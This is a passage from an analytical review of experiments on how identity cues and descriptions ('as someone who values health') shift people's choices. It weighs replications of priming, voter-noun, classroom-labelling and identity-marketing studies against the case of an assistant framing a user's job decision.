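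Between 35% and 53% of the students in each group said afterwards that they had some doubt they would be paid as promised. When Benjamin and colleagues excluded these students, the effect on non-immigrant black students' patience stayed about the same size but was no longer significant, since the sample had shrunk by 41%. The racial cue also had two new effects, making white students more patient and non-immigrant black students less willing to gamble. Benjamin and colleagues advise caution about these results, partly because asking about payment may itself have made some students doubt it. Because the results change this much with the choice of sample, they are weak evidence for any particular racial norm.

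The experiment provides some evidence against two rival explanations. At Michigan, 90% of students said they had not been thinking about what the experimenters wanted, and none of the others guessed anything involving race or gender. People aren't always aware of what influenced them, but these answers make a crude demand effect less likely. The cues also had no effect on an anxiety questionnaire or a short maths quiz, so stress probably didn't drive the results.

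Gender cues did not change participants' patience or willingness to gamble. Cohn and Maréchal cite two later studies suggesting that gender or family cues can affect altruism and competitiveness, so the null result may not extend to every kind of decision.

An online atlas of replications lists one retest of the study by Benjamin and colleagues, conducted by Fiala and others (2026), and classes it as failed because the main results "were not robust to the new data". The retest was part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to check findings across the social sciences. According to Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, the replication teams used the original materials when relevant and available, and other researchers reviewed their plans in advance. Most of their studies were large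 enough to have an excellent chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

The atlas entry gives no sample size or estimate. SCORE counted a replication as unsuccessful on the main measure if it found no significant effect in the original direction. The effect could therefore have been near zero, reversed, or too small for the new study to detect. About half the papers that SCORE retested did not replicate on this measure, so the failure is not unusual. But it is the only retest in the atlas, and it removes much of the reason for confidence in the Harvard result, which had strong statistical support within a single sample of 71 students.

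### Students' roles and cultures

In *The conflicting choices of alternating selves*, LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk cued identities whose norms seemed clear beforehand, whereas Benjamin and colleagues used cues to discover a group's norm. The identities were roles, such as student and family member, and cultures, such as Chinese and American. In every case, choices moved towards the norms of the salient identity.

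In 2003, Shafir described two experiments of this kind that he had run with LeBoeuf. One used the tension between studying and socialising at university. Half the undergraduates completed a survey about topics such as co-ed dormitory bathrooms, and the other half completed one about political issues relevant to students. The experimenters expected the first survey to bring campus social life to mind and the second to evoke a more scholarly identity. The students then made hypothetical choices between a serious option and a more frivolous one, such as *The Economist* and *Cosmopolitan*, or the film *Before Night Falls* and the light comedy *Chocolat*. Those who had completed the political survey chose the serious options more often.

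The effect appeared only among students who identified strongly with the cued identity, which is fairly good evidence for salience. A survey about politics may make people want to read about politics, so a student could choose *The Economist* without thinking of themselves as a scholar, but a simple reminder of politics should have affected the other students too. The evidence is not conclusive, because students who see themselves as scholars may also be the ones most interested in politics.

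The comparison also lacks a neutral group. If 60% of students choose the serious magazine after one survey and 45% after the other, the first survey may have raised the figure, the second may have lowered it, or both. The same problem would arise with the job offer if researchers compared answers given "as a parent" with those given "as someone ambitious about your career" but never asked the plain question. They would learn that the wording matters, but not which wording changed the answers people would otherwise have given.

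In the other experiment, the participants were born in China, Taiwan or elsewhere in East Asia and had lived in the United States for an average of almost 16 years. To cue a Chinese identity, the experimenters gave half of them all the materials in Chinese and asked them to name their birthplace and a Chinese landmark. The others received everything in English, with questions about the town where they lived and an American landmark.

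Everyone then considered four scenarios. They chose between a car in an unusual colour and one in a traditional colour, and between a new restaurant dish and a traditional meal. They also decided whether to return a favour and whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating but both do worse if neither cooperates than if both do. The experimenters scored the answers from 0 for the stereotypically Chinese option to 1 for the stereotypically American one. Scores were reliably higher after the American cue.

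It is hard to tell how much of this is due to identity, because the two groups also read different languages. A question in Chinese about ordering dinner may bring to mind a different restaurant and different company from the same question in English. Someone could then answer the two differently because they had imagined a different evening, even if their sense of who they were had not changed. Asking both sets of questions in English would have removed this problem but would probably have weakened the cue.

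An identity can also become salient because someone casts doubt on it. In an experiment by Guendelman, Cheryan and Monin (2011), asking Asian Americans whether they spoke English made them more likely to name a typically American dish as their favourite food. Self-image models seem to fit this result better than a weighting model, which would explain it as a pull towards an American norm. The question implies that the person might not be fully American, and naming a hamburger is a way of responding to the insult. If so, participants were defending their identity to the person who questioned it, and a neutral reminder of being American might not have the same effect.

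### Religion and cooperation

Benjamin and Choi used the same approach to study religion in later work with Geoffrey Fisher. One of their tasks was a public goods game, in which players decide how much of their money to put into a common pot. In a typical version, four people start with $10 each, and the experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with $20, but a player who keeps their $10 while the other three contribute all of theirs gets $25.

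Cohn and Maréchal report that when experimenters made religious identity salient, Protestants contributed more to a common pot and Catholics contributed less. The cue had no effect on patience, work effort or altruistic giving. The result for giving suggests that the cue didn't simply make Protestants kinder and Catholics meaner. People often contribute to a common pot only if they expect others to do the same, so the cue could have reduced Catholics' contributions by changing what they expected of the other players, without changing how much they cared about anyone.

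Religious cues don't always work through religious identity. Shariff and Norenzayan found that religious cues made people give more to others, but the increase was the same for believers and atheists, and reminders of secular institutions such as courts had a similar effect. Atheists have no religious identity to activate, so the likelier explanation is that both kinds of reminder made people think about right and wrong. McKay and colleagues found that religious cues made people more willing to punish unfair behaviour at their own expense, but only if those people had previously given money to a religious organisation. This looks more like an effect of identity, assuming that past donations are a reasonable sign of identification.

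Ethnic cues have also had uneven effects in studies of cooperation. Chen and colleagues found that Asian-American students favoured their own group more after an ethnic cue, while white students did not. Berge and colleagues expected to find ethnic favouritism in Kenya but found no sign of it, with or without a cue.

Ross and Ward found that people cooperated much less in a game like the prisoner's dilemma when the experimenters called it the "Wall Street" game than when they called it the "community" game. Shafir suggests that the "Wall Street" name induces a competitive identity. But players may also take the name as information that their partner will compete, and cooperating with someone who won't cooperate in return is a poor idea whatever identity they have in mind. Asking players to predict their partner's move would help separate the two explanations.

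### Honesty among prisoners and bankers

Cohn, Maréchal and Noll asked inmates of a maximum-security prison to toss coins in private and report the results, and paid them only when they reported heads. Nobody could tell whether an individual inmate had lied, but the experimenters could estimate how much a group had cheated, because honest reports should average about 50% heads. If a group reported 580 heads in 1,000 tosses, for example, its members had probably reported about 80 of the 500 or so tails as heads.

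Inmates cheated significantly more when the experimenters had first reminded them of their criminal identity. In a follow-up at the same prison, the cue brought crime-related thoughts to mind, a check that many priming studies leave out. Ordinary citizens did not cheat more after reminders of crime, which suggests that thoughts of crime alone are not enough to increase cheating. Cohn and Maréchal conclude that the cue affects only people who already have a criminal identity. That is reasonable, but the prisoners may also have taken a questionnaire about their convictions as a sign that the experimenters expected little of them.

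Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) used the same design with bank employees. Those reminded of their profession before a similar coin-tossing task cheated more than a control group. Neither students nor employees in other industries cheated reliably more after comparable reminders. The researchers took this as evidence that the norms of the banking industry encourage dishonesty. Their conclusion had obvious appeal after several years of scandals over interest rates and foreign exchange.

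The comparison with other industries is less decisive than it seems, because a cue can have a statistically significant effect on bankers and not on other people even if the two effects are similar in size. This is especially likely when one group is smaller or its behaviour more variable. To show that bankers are different, researchers need to test the difference between the groups' responses directly.

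Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with bankers in other countries and did not find a significant increase in cheating. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal replied that banks can refuse to take part, so the ones that agreed to the retest may have been unusually honest. This is a fair point, but it also applies to the original experiment, because that bank had agreed to take part too. Together, the studies give little support to a claim about bankers in general, but they are compatible with the cue increasing cheating in some banks and not in others.

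Conformity to norms could explain this if norms differ between banks, but testing that would require asking employees beforehand what their colleagues consider acceptable.

In a separate experiment by Cohn and colleagues on financial risk, reminding bank employees of their profession made them less willing to take risks. This result was more surprising, because banks are usually criticized for a culture that encourages recklessness, and employees acting out that public image should have taken more risks. They may have been following a real professional norm of care with money, or the cue may have reminded them of supervisors and compliance departments. Either way, the result suggests that a group's reputation can be a poor guide to its norms.

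Cohn and Maréchal take failed replications of well-known priming studies seriously, and concede that it is often hard to establish which idea a cue has brought to mind. They argue that other methods in economics have similar weaknesses, since researchers who work with survey or market data can rarely rule out every other cause either. That is true, but an experimenter can add better controls, such as the prison study's check on crime-related thoughts and its comparison group.

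### After the cue

Few of these experiments can show how long an effect lasts, because the choice comes within minutes of the cue. Benjamin and colleagues varied the order of the tasks in their second experiment, which let them confirm that the effect on patience was still present after about 12 minutes. The effect was largest at the end of that period, but mainly because the students without the cue had become more impatient, so it is hard to tell whether the cue's own influence was growing, fading or steady.

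A brief effect can still have lasting consequences. Benjamin and colleagues give the example of a worker who happens to be thinking about race while enrolling in a 401(k), an American workplace pension, and therefore chooses a higher savings rate. Most households rarely revisit such decisions, so the rate could stay in place for years. Similarly, a few minutes of thinking as a parent may be enough for the user with the job offer to write an email turning it down.

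Shafir predicts that if everyday settings keep cueing the same identity, people's decisions there will be consistently more extreme than their "true average", roughly what they would choose across all their identities. An experiment with a single cue can't test this, because years of exposure might strengthen the effect, or people might stop noticing cues they encounter every day.

The use of student participants also limits the conclusions. In the control group at Temple and Michigan, black students chose safe payments slightly less often than white students did, whereas in national surveys of older Americans, black respondents are more averse to risk than white respondents. Benjamin and colleagues argue that a cue should still shift choices in the same direction in the wider population, as long as the norm lies on the same side of people's own preferences there as it does among students.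 Even then, the size of the effect will almost certainly differ.

Unlike most researchers in this area, LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk also asked how people felt about their choices later. In *The conflicting choices of alternating selves*, participants were less satisfied with what they had chosen if a different identity was salient when they evaluated or used it than when they chose it. This counts against the idea that the cue merely changed what people told the experimenters. It also suggests that, in everyday life, people may regret a choice because the setting has changed, even if they have learned nothing new about what they chose.

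Suppose the user is at home, thinking as a parent, and turns down the job. On this evidence, they are likely to feel worse about refusing when they are at the office the next morning, thinking as a professional. If they had accepted at the office, they might have felt worse about accepting once they got home. The user can't tell from this regret which decision was the mistake, because each looks worse when they are thinking in the other role. They could try to decide in the role in which they will live with the result, but they will live with the result of this decision as both a parent and a professional.

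## Experiments that describe the person in the request

Most of the laboratory cues left people to connect an identity with the choice themselves. Describing the person in the request, with words such as "as someone who values health", makes the connection explicit. Researchers have tested such wording on voters, schoolchildren and shoppers. In the best-known success, people who answered questions about "being a voter" were much more likely to vote. Three much larger experiments did not reproduce the increase, and the two research teams disagree about why.

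### Voting and being a voter

Bryan, Walton and colleagues (2011), in *Motivating Voter Turnout by Invoking the Self*, gave people a short online survey just before an election. Some answered questions about voting, such as how important it was to them "to vote in the upcoming election". Others answered the same questions worded with a noun, such as how important it was "to be a voter in the upcoming election". The researchers reasoned that the noun would make voting a way to earn a description that most people would like to deserve.

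In the first experiment, with 34 people, the noun raised interest in registering to vote from 3.4 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. The other two experiments used official records to see who had voted. Among 88 Californians in the 2008 presidential election, turnout was 95.5% with the noun and 81.8% with the verb. Among 214 people in New Jersey's 2009 election for governor, turnout was 89.9% with the noun and 79.0% with the verb.

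These differences are large, but the samples were very small. If the two Californian groups were equal in size, 42 of 44 people voted in one and 36 of 44 in the other, a difference of six people. Assuming equal groups in both experiments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 27 percentage points for the Californian effect and from about 1 to 20 for the New Jersey effect.

The estimated effects are also far larger than those of most campaigns to raise turnout. In *Subtle linguistic cues may not affect voter behavior*, Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) cite averages of 2.9 points for phone calls from volunteers and 2.3 points for letters that threaten to publicise the names of people who don't vote. In their *Reply to Bryan et al*, they note that only 18.2% of the Californians in the verb group did not vote. The noun could have added 13.7 points only if it had led about three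 quarters of the people who would otherwise not have voted to do so. That is a good reason to think the estimate is too high, but not that the true effect is zero.

Even if the effect is real, the noun may not be what causes it. In Language Log's *Don't read this post*, the linguist David Beaver suggested that the important difference is between a lasting property of a person and something they do once. If so, asking people how important it is to them to vote in elections should work fairly well without the noun "voter". He also noted that "be a voter in the upcoming election" is slightly odd English, so people may have paid more attention to it.

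The noun question presents being a voter as something a person can achieve by voting, while the assistant's phrase "As someone who values health" assumes the description is already true. The voting experiments are therefore only indirect evidence about the assistant's wording, but the noun wording has been tested more thoroughly than any other of this type.

### The first large test

Gerber and colleagues ran their first test by telephone during the 2014 primary elections in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee. Callers asked 2,236 registered voters the noun questions and 2,232 the verb questions. Turnout was 30.1% in the noun group and 31.1% in the verb group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3.8 points in favour of the verb to 1.8 points in favour of the noun.

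The test had two other groups, which help to show that some of these people could be persuaded to vote. One group answered a question about grocery shopping. The other heard a single question that mentioned the coming primary and said many citizens would probably vote in it. This ordinary reminder raised turnout by 2.1 points compared with the grocery question. The noun survey raised it by 0.9 points and the verb survey by 1.3, but neither increase was statistically significant.

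People seem to have noticed the wording, because those who heard the noun gave more favourable answers about taking part in the election than those who heard the verb on seven of the ten survey questions. So the noun may have changed what people said about voting without changing whether they voted.

Three of the original four researchers replied that primaries were the wrong elections to study. They argued that people value being a voter only when an election feels important, and nearly half of these primaries had just one candidate. They asked people to imagine either a close race for governor or an uncompetitive primary, and those who imagined the close race said being a voter would matter more to how they saw themselves.

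Gerber and colleagues answered that the 2011 article did not mention this condition. They also looked at the districts where the closest primary was decided by less than 5%. Among the 829 people in those districts, the noun's advantage was 0.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. This second reply is not very strong, because a close primary for the House of Representatives may still attract little attention, and the estimate is too imprecise to exclude an effect of 5 points. But they were right that the original researchers had named the condition only after the result came in.

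### A second test and its reanalysis

The next test took place in November 2015, during elections for governor in Kentucky, Louisiana and Mississippi and for mayor in Houston. Like the original researchers, Gerber's team used an online survey, this time with 3,078 participants. They again found no benefit from the noun. They estimated that it lowered turnout by about 2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

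Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, reanalysed the data and came to the opposite conclusion.

One difference was timing. In the original experiments, people took the survey the day before the election or before 9 a.m. on election day. In 2015, participants took it at any time from three days before the election until the polls closed. Nobody checked whether they had already voted, in which case the survey could not have affected their turnout. In Houston, 39% of all votes had been cast before the experiment began.

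The other was about the statistics. The published model adjusted for 95 background variables, many of them closely related, such as whether someone had voted in each of 15 earlier elections. With so many overlapping adjustments, a few participants can strongly influence the estimate. Bryan and his co-authors calculated that about 7% of participants had more influence than a standard guideline allows, while none did in simpler models.

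In an unadjusted analysis of only the people surveyed the day before the election, the noun raised turnout by 5.8 points (p = 0.036). That test was one-tailed, meaning it counted only results in the predicted direction. The two-tailed p-value would be about 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

They then ran 1,200 versions of the analysis, with different adjustments and different days. The median estimate was a rise of 2.9 points. They shuffled the noun and verb labels at random 10,000 times and repeated all the analyses each time to see whether chance could explain this. Only 2.4% of the shuffles gave a median as large. This is a sensible way to show how much a result depends on the analyst's choices, and it makes the published estimate look unusually low. But it doesn't add evidence, because all 1,200 analyses use the same people.

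The effect looked strongest, with a median of 4.2 points, among people who took the survey one or two days before the election. Bryan and his co-authors treat this as a discovery about how long the motivation lasts. They may be right, but they chose the two-day window after looking at the data, and the original experiments used a different one. A new experiment would have to confirm the finding.

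On balance, the reanalysis is a fair criticism of the second test, which gives weaker evidence against an effect of the noun than its authors claimed. But the reanalysis also gives little support to the original figures, since even in the most favourable two-day window the estimated effect is less than half what the first experiments suggested.

### The 2016 presidential election

In *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020) tried to address the objection about context with an experiment in the 2016 presidential election. They preregistered the design and analysis, then surveyed 2,219 registered voters in seven states, including California and New Jersey, the day before the election. Turnout was 75.9% in the noun group, 78.5% in the verb group, and 77.8% in a third group that answered questions about shopping.

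The noun group's turnout was 2.6 points lower than the verb group's. The paper gives one-sided confidence intervals with no meaningful upper limit, but its standard error of 2.0 points implies a two-sided 95% interval from about −6.5 to 1.3. That interval excludes the original effects of 11 and 14 points and the 4.2 points from the reanalysis.

| Election | People in noun and verb groups | Turnout with the verb (%) | Change with the noun (points) |
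|---|---|---|---|
| California, president, 2008 | 88 | 81.8 | +13.7 |
| New Jersey, governor, 2009 | 214 | 79.0 | +10.9 |
| Three states, primaries, 2014 | 4,468 | 31.1 | −1.0 |
| Three governors and Houston mayor, 2015 | 3,078 | 44 | −2 |
| Seven states, president, 2016 | 1,678 | 78.5 | −2.6 |

The 2016 experiment addresses most of the objections. Few elections have had more attention, and the timing matched the original. The result doesn't depend on many adjustments, because the unadjusted difference between the groups favours the verb.

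The researchers excluded people who had voted by post in 2014, but they did not ask participants whether they had already voted in 2016. This probably diluted any effect somewhat. But suppose the noun "voter" raised turnout by 11 points among people who could still vote. Nearly nine in ten participants would have had to vote before taking the survey for the average effect to fall to 1.3 points, the top of the interval.

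The other gap concerns the closest races. In Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania, where forecasters expected a tight contest, turnout was 0.8 points higher with the noun. The interval runs from about −5 to 6.5, so an effect of 3 points in a tight, prominent race is still possible, but an effect of 11 is not plausible.

The results for single states show how the original figures could have arisen by chance. In Ohio, with 223 people in the two groups, the noun appeared to raise turnout by 10.7 points, so an experiment run only there would have seemed to replicate the original finding. In California, with 290 people, the noun appeared to lower turnout by 9.8 points. In New Jersey, where the 2009 experiment had found a rise of almost 11 points, the difference was 0.1 points.

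FORRT's *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, classes the 2015 and 2016 experiments as failed replications. It takes the outcomes from the papers' abstracts, so it does not independently assess the reanalysis. All three large tests came from the same group at Yale, and a test by researchers with no stake in the argument would be welcome. Still, the later comparisons included more than 9,000 people, compared with about 300 in the original ones, so it is reasonable to conclude that the noun has little or no effect on turnout in most elections.

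Bryan told National Geographic, in *The power of nouns*, that a noun works only if it describes an identity people want, and that "environmentalist" and "energy saver" don't seem desirable enough.

### Telling children that they are tidy

A more direct method is to tell people what they are like. Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, compared this with ordinary persuasion in an American school. One group of fifth-graders heard repeatedly that they were neat and tidy people, another heard that they should be neat and tidy, and a control group heard neither. The children who were called tidy improved the most.

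Cass (2014), a student's blog post about the experiment, gives more of the design. Each group was one classroom, and the treatment lasted eight days. Before the treatment, 15% of children in the class that would hear it was tidy put a piece of waste paper in the bin, compared with 16% in the persuasion class and 20% in the control class. Two weeks after the treatment, the "tidy" class had kept its improvement, while the persuasion class had fallen slightly below the control class.

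When the teacher first used the label, it was false as a description of what most of the class did with waste paper. The study is therefore unusually relevant to an assistant that describes a user wrongly, because a false description may change a person's behaviour if they come to believe it.

Miller and his co-authors offer a plausible explanation. Telling children to be tidy implies that they are untidy, while telling them that they are tidy avoids this criticism and hides the fact that the teacher wants something. "As someone who values health" could have the same advantage over "you should think about your health", which many adults would find annoying.

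This evidence is weaker than it first appears because each treatment was tested in only one classroom. Nobody can separate the effect of the label from other differences between the classes, such as a popular child who started using the bin. According to Cass, the teacher also praised the "tidy" class for not dropping sweet wrappers, and praise for good behaviour may work whether or not it changes how children see themselves.

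The second study raises the same doubt. Second-graders who were repeatedly told that they were good at maths, or that they were motivated to do well, improved more than children who were urged to do well or left alone. But children who were simply rewarded for solving problems also did well. Macmillan's *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*, a textbook figure based on the data, includes results from tests several weeks later, so the gains were not just an immediate reaction.

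Neither study has been scrutinized nearly as much as the voting experiments. The result also can't be assumed to hold for adults. The children were young and heard a description for days from a teacher they had reason to believe. The user with the job offer hears a description once, from software, and has decades of evidence about how much they value their health.

### Values that are central to the self

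In *Motivated Decision Making* (2002), Bas Verplanken and Rob Holland reported six studies of who responds when a value comes to mind. Several of the studies concerned environmental values. Verplanken and Holland first measured how central those values were to each participant's self-concept. They then brought the values to mind for some participants and asked them to choose between products, such as television sets that differed in environmental impact and other features.

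Activating environmental values led people to pay more attention to the environmental information, give it more weight, and choose the greener product, but only when those values were central to how they saw themselves. People who thought the environment mattered, but not as part of who they were, chose much as they would have without the activation.

The result fits the weighting model well, because participants gave more weight to information they already had and did not have to learn anything new about the products. The result also agrees with LeBoeuf, Shafir and Bayuk's finding that cues affected only people who identified with the cued identity.

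Verplanken and Holland did not assign centrality at random, though, which would have been nearly impossible. People who see themselves as environmentalists probably know more about electricity use and have more practice comparing products by it, so a reminder may help them more for reasons that have little to do with their self-concept. To check this, researchers could first teach all participants the relevant facts and then see whether centrality still made a difference.

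In another of the six studies, Verplanken and Holland made people more aware of themselves and found that those with central altruistic values gave more to charity. Giving money away takes no expertise, so the whole pattern is less likely to depend on knowledge of products. Even so, the studies date from before preregistration was common. Findings that a cue works only in one subgroup also most need a large, independent retest, because a subgroup of 200 people can easily produce an impressive number, as the voting experiments show.

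The studies also activated a value without telling participants that they held it. An assistant that says "as someone who values health" tells the user that they hold the value. This may activate the value in people for whom it is central, but it may also irritate them by presuming to know what they value.

### When a message tells people what their identity requires

Bhattacharjee, Berger and Menon studied that irritation in advertising in *When Identity Marketing Backfires* (2014). They distinguished messages that only refer to an identity, such as "A good choice for green consumers," from messages that define it, such as "The only good choice for green consumers!", which defines what a green consumer must buy.

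They first asked 59 marketing executives which slogan they would use for an environmentally friendly soap. The defining message was chosen by 47.5%, the referring message by 33.9%, and one that mentioned no identity by 18.6%. The executives also predicted that the defining message would sell the most soap.

The researchers then showed the slogans to 243 students, staff and local residents at the University of Pennsylvania. Half had just written about being a friend to the environment, and the other half about being a friend to their peers. Everyone rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely they were to buy the soap.

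Among people with the green identity in mind, the average was 3.45 when the slogan mentioned no identity, 4.36 when it referred to green consumers, and 2.74 when it defined what green consumers should buy. So the executives were right that mentioning the identity helps, but wrong about also defining what those consumers should buy. Among people who had written about their peers, the slogan made no significant difference.

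Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the fall to a loss of agency. People buy green products partly to express who they are, and they express less by buying one if an advertisement says every green consumer must. In line with this, people who had the green identity in mind and saw the defining slogan agreed less that the soap let them "freely express who I am".

A simpler explanation is that "the only good choice" is hard to believe. But we might expect an implausible claim to put off both groups, and this one put off only the people with the green identity in mind. The explanation could still be right, because people who have just been thinking about the environment may be quicker to remember that other green soaps exist.

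The next experiment is harder to explain that way. The researchers asked 162 parents to recall two occasions when they had felt certain, or two when they had felt uncertain, and then asked about their children. Earlier research had found that this procedure makes people feel more or less sure of themselves as parents. The parents then saw an advertisement that described a sunscreen either as great for "you and your kids" or as the only sunscreen for a responsible parent.

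Parents who felt certain were less likely to buy after the "responsible parent" version than after the other, averaging 3.50 compared with 4.40. Parents who felt uncertain were more likely to buy after it, averaging 4.44 compared with 3.73. If the claim were simply unbelievable, it should not have attracted the uncertain parents. Self-image models predict a similar pattern, because a person who doubts their devotion has more to gain from proving it.

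There is reason for some caution about the reversal. The two groups' certainty was not very different, as the uncertain parents still rated theirs at 5.64 out of 7, against 6.15 for the others. The effect among uncertain parents was also only just statistically significant, with about 40 people seeing each advertisement.

In a fourth experiment, 104 sports fans saw one of two real slogans for the television service DirecTV. One said that anyone who called themselves a sports fan had to have it, and the other promised all the sports they loved in one place. Among fans who strongly dislike being told what to do, the average likelihood of buying was 2.25 with the first slogan and 3.90 with the second. Among fans who don't mind much, the averages were 3.22 and 3.59, a difference that could be due to chance. The slogans differ in more than how much they pressure the reader, since only the second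 mentions a benefit of the service.

All these results concern what people said they would buy. Tami Kim and her co-authors went further, using both laboratory and field studies to examine products aimed at particular groups, as the University of Virginia describes in *Identity-Based Alienation*. Esade's *Calculators for women?* reports evidence that people avoid a product when its marketing makes them feel pushed into a category, though less so when the maker targets several groups or has a clear need to tell the products apart. This supports the general idea that naming an identity can put people off, but the contrast between referring and defining still needs to be retested.

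### Four kinds of ascription

The description "as someone who values health" could be true and central to how the user sees themselves, true but peripheral, or false. The user could also feel it as pressure, whether or not it is accurate. The table applies each body of evidence to these four cases. Most of the entries are extrapolations, since none of the researchers tested all four.

| Evidence | True and central | True but peripheral | False | Felt as pressure |
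|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun wording, in the large tests | Little or no change | Little or no change | Little or no change | No prediction |
| Calling children tidy | Towards the label | Towards the label | Towards the label, if believed | Weaker effect |
| Activating a value | Towards the value | No change | No change | No prediction |
| Identity in advertising | Towards the option, if the message only refers to the identity | Little change | Little change | Away from the option, unless the person is unsure of the identity |

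The first row uses turnout data from the 2014 primaries. Past voting is a rough guide to whether people see themselves as voters. The noun did not raise turnout among people who had voted in a primary before (59.6% with the noun, 63.2% with the verb) or among people with no record of voting (3.2% with the noun, 3.5% with the verb). Neither difference was significant.

When a description of the user is true and central to who they are, three of the four rows predict some movement towards the value it names. A user who sees looking after their health as part of who they are would give more weight to the lost sleep and become more likely to refuse the job. The movement should be small if they were already thinking about sleep, and an assistant that knows the user well will often mention things they have already considered.

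When the user holds the value but it isn't central to them, Verplanken and Holland's studies suggest that the user will answer much as they would have answered the plain question. The classroom experiment suggests otherwise, since tidiness presumably wasn't central to the children's self-concept at the start. Repetition is the most likely reason for the difference. One mention of health may have no effect, but mentioning it in every conversation for a month might gradually make it seem more important to the user. None of these studies tested that on adults.

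The effect of a false description is the hardest to predict. Adults can usually reject a description that doesn't fit, and then it should not change their choice, though it may annoy them. But "values health" is vague and flattering, so few people would reject it outright, and a user who accepts it may refuse the job to live up to a description they would never have chosen. This danger is greater for descriptions people would like to be true than for neutral or insulting ones.

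A user who feels pressured may move in the opposite direction. "As someone who values health, what would you prefer?" only refers to a value, but "Anyone who really valued their health would turn this down" defines what the value requires. A user who is confident about their health might then lean towards the job, partly to show that the decision is theirs, while an unsure user might do as they are told. Either answer would depend on how the user reacted to the assistant, so it would be a poor guide to how much they mind losing sleep.

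## Survey experiments in which two identities conflict

The user with the job offer is both a parent and a professional, and the two identities lead to different answers. Most of the experiments so far differ from this case because they made only one identity salient. Political scientists have studied more similar cases, since a voter's party, class, religion and family often give the voter reasons to support different policies. Some of their surveys remind people of two opposed identities. Others test whether people who name different main identities also want different policies.

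### Parents who are also Democrats

For *The Influence of Competing Identity Primes on Political Preferences* (2013), the political scientist Samara Klar surveyed parents in Illinois's 9th congressional district who identified with the Democratic Party. The article covers three issues on which earlier research had found that parents and Democrats tend to differ. Parents worry more about the deficit their children will inherit, while Democrats favour welfare spending in a recession. Parents want more spending against terrorism, and Democrats want less. Parents support long prison sentences for sex offenders, while Democrats prefer rehabilitation.

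Klar wrote three versions of the party prime and three of the parent prime. In each set, the weakest version only mentioned the group, the next appealed to its political influence, and the strongest described a threat to it. She paired each party prime with each parent prime, which gave nine combinations. One participant might read about a threat to parents along with a passing mention of Democrats, and another might read about threats to both groups.

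When the two primes were equally strong, they cancelled each other out, and preferences did not differ from those of a control group. When only one identity was under threat, preferences followed that identity. Klar writes in a summary for The Society Pages that Democratic parents strongly supported Democratic policies after a threat to their party's principles, but after a threat to parental concerns they backed policies that protect children, regardless of their party's position.

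Salience alone probably did not produce this result. A bare mention of parenthood does little more than prime that identity, but a message about a threat to parents also makes a factual claim. Someone who learns that children are in danger has a new reason to favour longer prison sentences, whether or not they are a parent. The appeal to influence has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it suggests that speaking up for the group might achieve something.

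Fear alone is a less likely explanation. It might make people harsher towards sex offenders and more supportive of spending against terrorism, but a threat to the party moved preferences the other way. Arguments could explain shifts in both directions, since each threat comes with its own argument. To separate the effect of arguments from that of salience, an experimenter could describe a threat to parents that is unrelated to the policy, such as the closure of local playgrounds, and then ask about prison sentences.

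The cancellation can also be read in two ways. Klar writes in her summary that Democratic parents who face equal threats "become ambivalent" and lose any strong preference, but a group can match the control group without being ambivalent. If Democratic parents in the control group average 5 on a seven-point scale, where 7 is the Democratic position and 4 is neutral, then people who read both primes should still average about 5 if the primes cancel, whereas ambivalence should move the average towards 4. A user for whom the primes cancel would return to what they thought before the assistant asked, while an ambivalent user would no longer know what they think.

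### Economic and cultural loyalties

A much larger experiment also studied people with conflicting identities, though it cued only one identity in each person. Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) surveyed 12,960 Americans for *Us vs Them* and preregistered their main analyses. Participants chose from a list the economic group that they and people like them found most threatening. The options included billionaires who evade taxes, Wall Street lobbyists, communists and trade union activists. A second list covered cultural groups, such as evangelicals, supporters of the National Rifle Association, the LGBTQ community and "cancel culture activists". The researchers classified participants who chose billionaires as economically progressive and those who chose trade union activists as economically conservative.

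The control group answered ten political questions before seeing either list. In the economic treatment, people chose their economic enemy first, and in the cultural treatment they chose their cultural enemy first. Neither treatment gave any facts about the policies.

Just over a quarter of the people in the two treatments had conflicting identities: they were economically progressive but culturally conservative, or the reverse. Which conflict the survey brought to mind should affect their political views. The table gives the gap in overall political views between cultural progressives and cultural conservatives, in standard deviations.

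| Participants | Gap after the cultural treatment | Gap after the economic treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Identities point the same way | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Identities point opposite ways | 0.23 | 0.03 |

The choice of treatment made no difference to the gap among people with consistent identities, but the gap almost vanished among people with conflicting identities when the economic conflict was salient. The 95% confidence interval for that change is about 0.08 to 0.32 standard deviations, so the change is probably real but may be small.

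Nearly all of the effect came from economic conservatives with progressive cultural views, who were about 0.16 standard deviations more conservative overall after the economic treatment than after the cultural one. Economic progressives with conservative cultural views were only 0.04 standard deviations more progressive, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The theory behind the experiment predicts a shift in both groups, so the result only partly supports it.

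This is the best evidence so far that salience can change which of a person's conflicting loyalties prevails. The sample is large, and the general increase in disagreement between opposed groups appeared in each of three survey waves. The increase remained after adjustment for party affiliation, so the treatments probably did not just remind people which party they supported.

But the treatments did more than cue an identity. Gennaioli and colleagues also had participants describe people who shared their enemy and explain why those people felt threatened. Before each political question, participants had to say whether their own group and the opposing group would disagree about it. Someone who has just written a few sentences on why ordinary people fear Wall Street has rehearsed an argument for higher taxes, even though the researchers supplied none. And someone who has just predicted that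 their group will disagree with its enemies may feel some pressure to take the group's side. The control group wrote about animals they liked and animals they found threatening, so they also thought about threat but did not rehearse political reasons.

### When the identity changes but the preference doesn't

If a cue works by changing which identity people consider their main one, people who name a different identity after the cue should also change their preferences. Kuo and Margalit (2010) tested this with three surveys in the United States and Georgia, reported in the Juan March Institute working paper *Measuring Individual Identity*.

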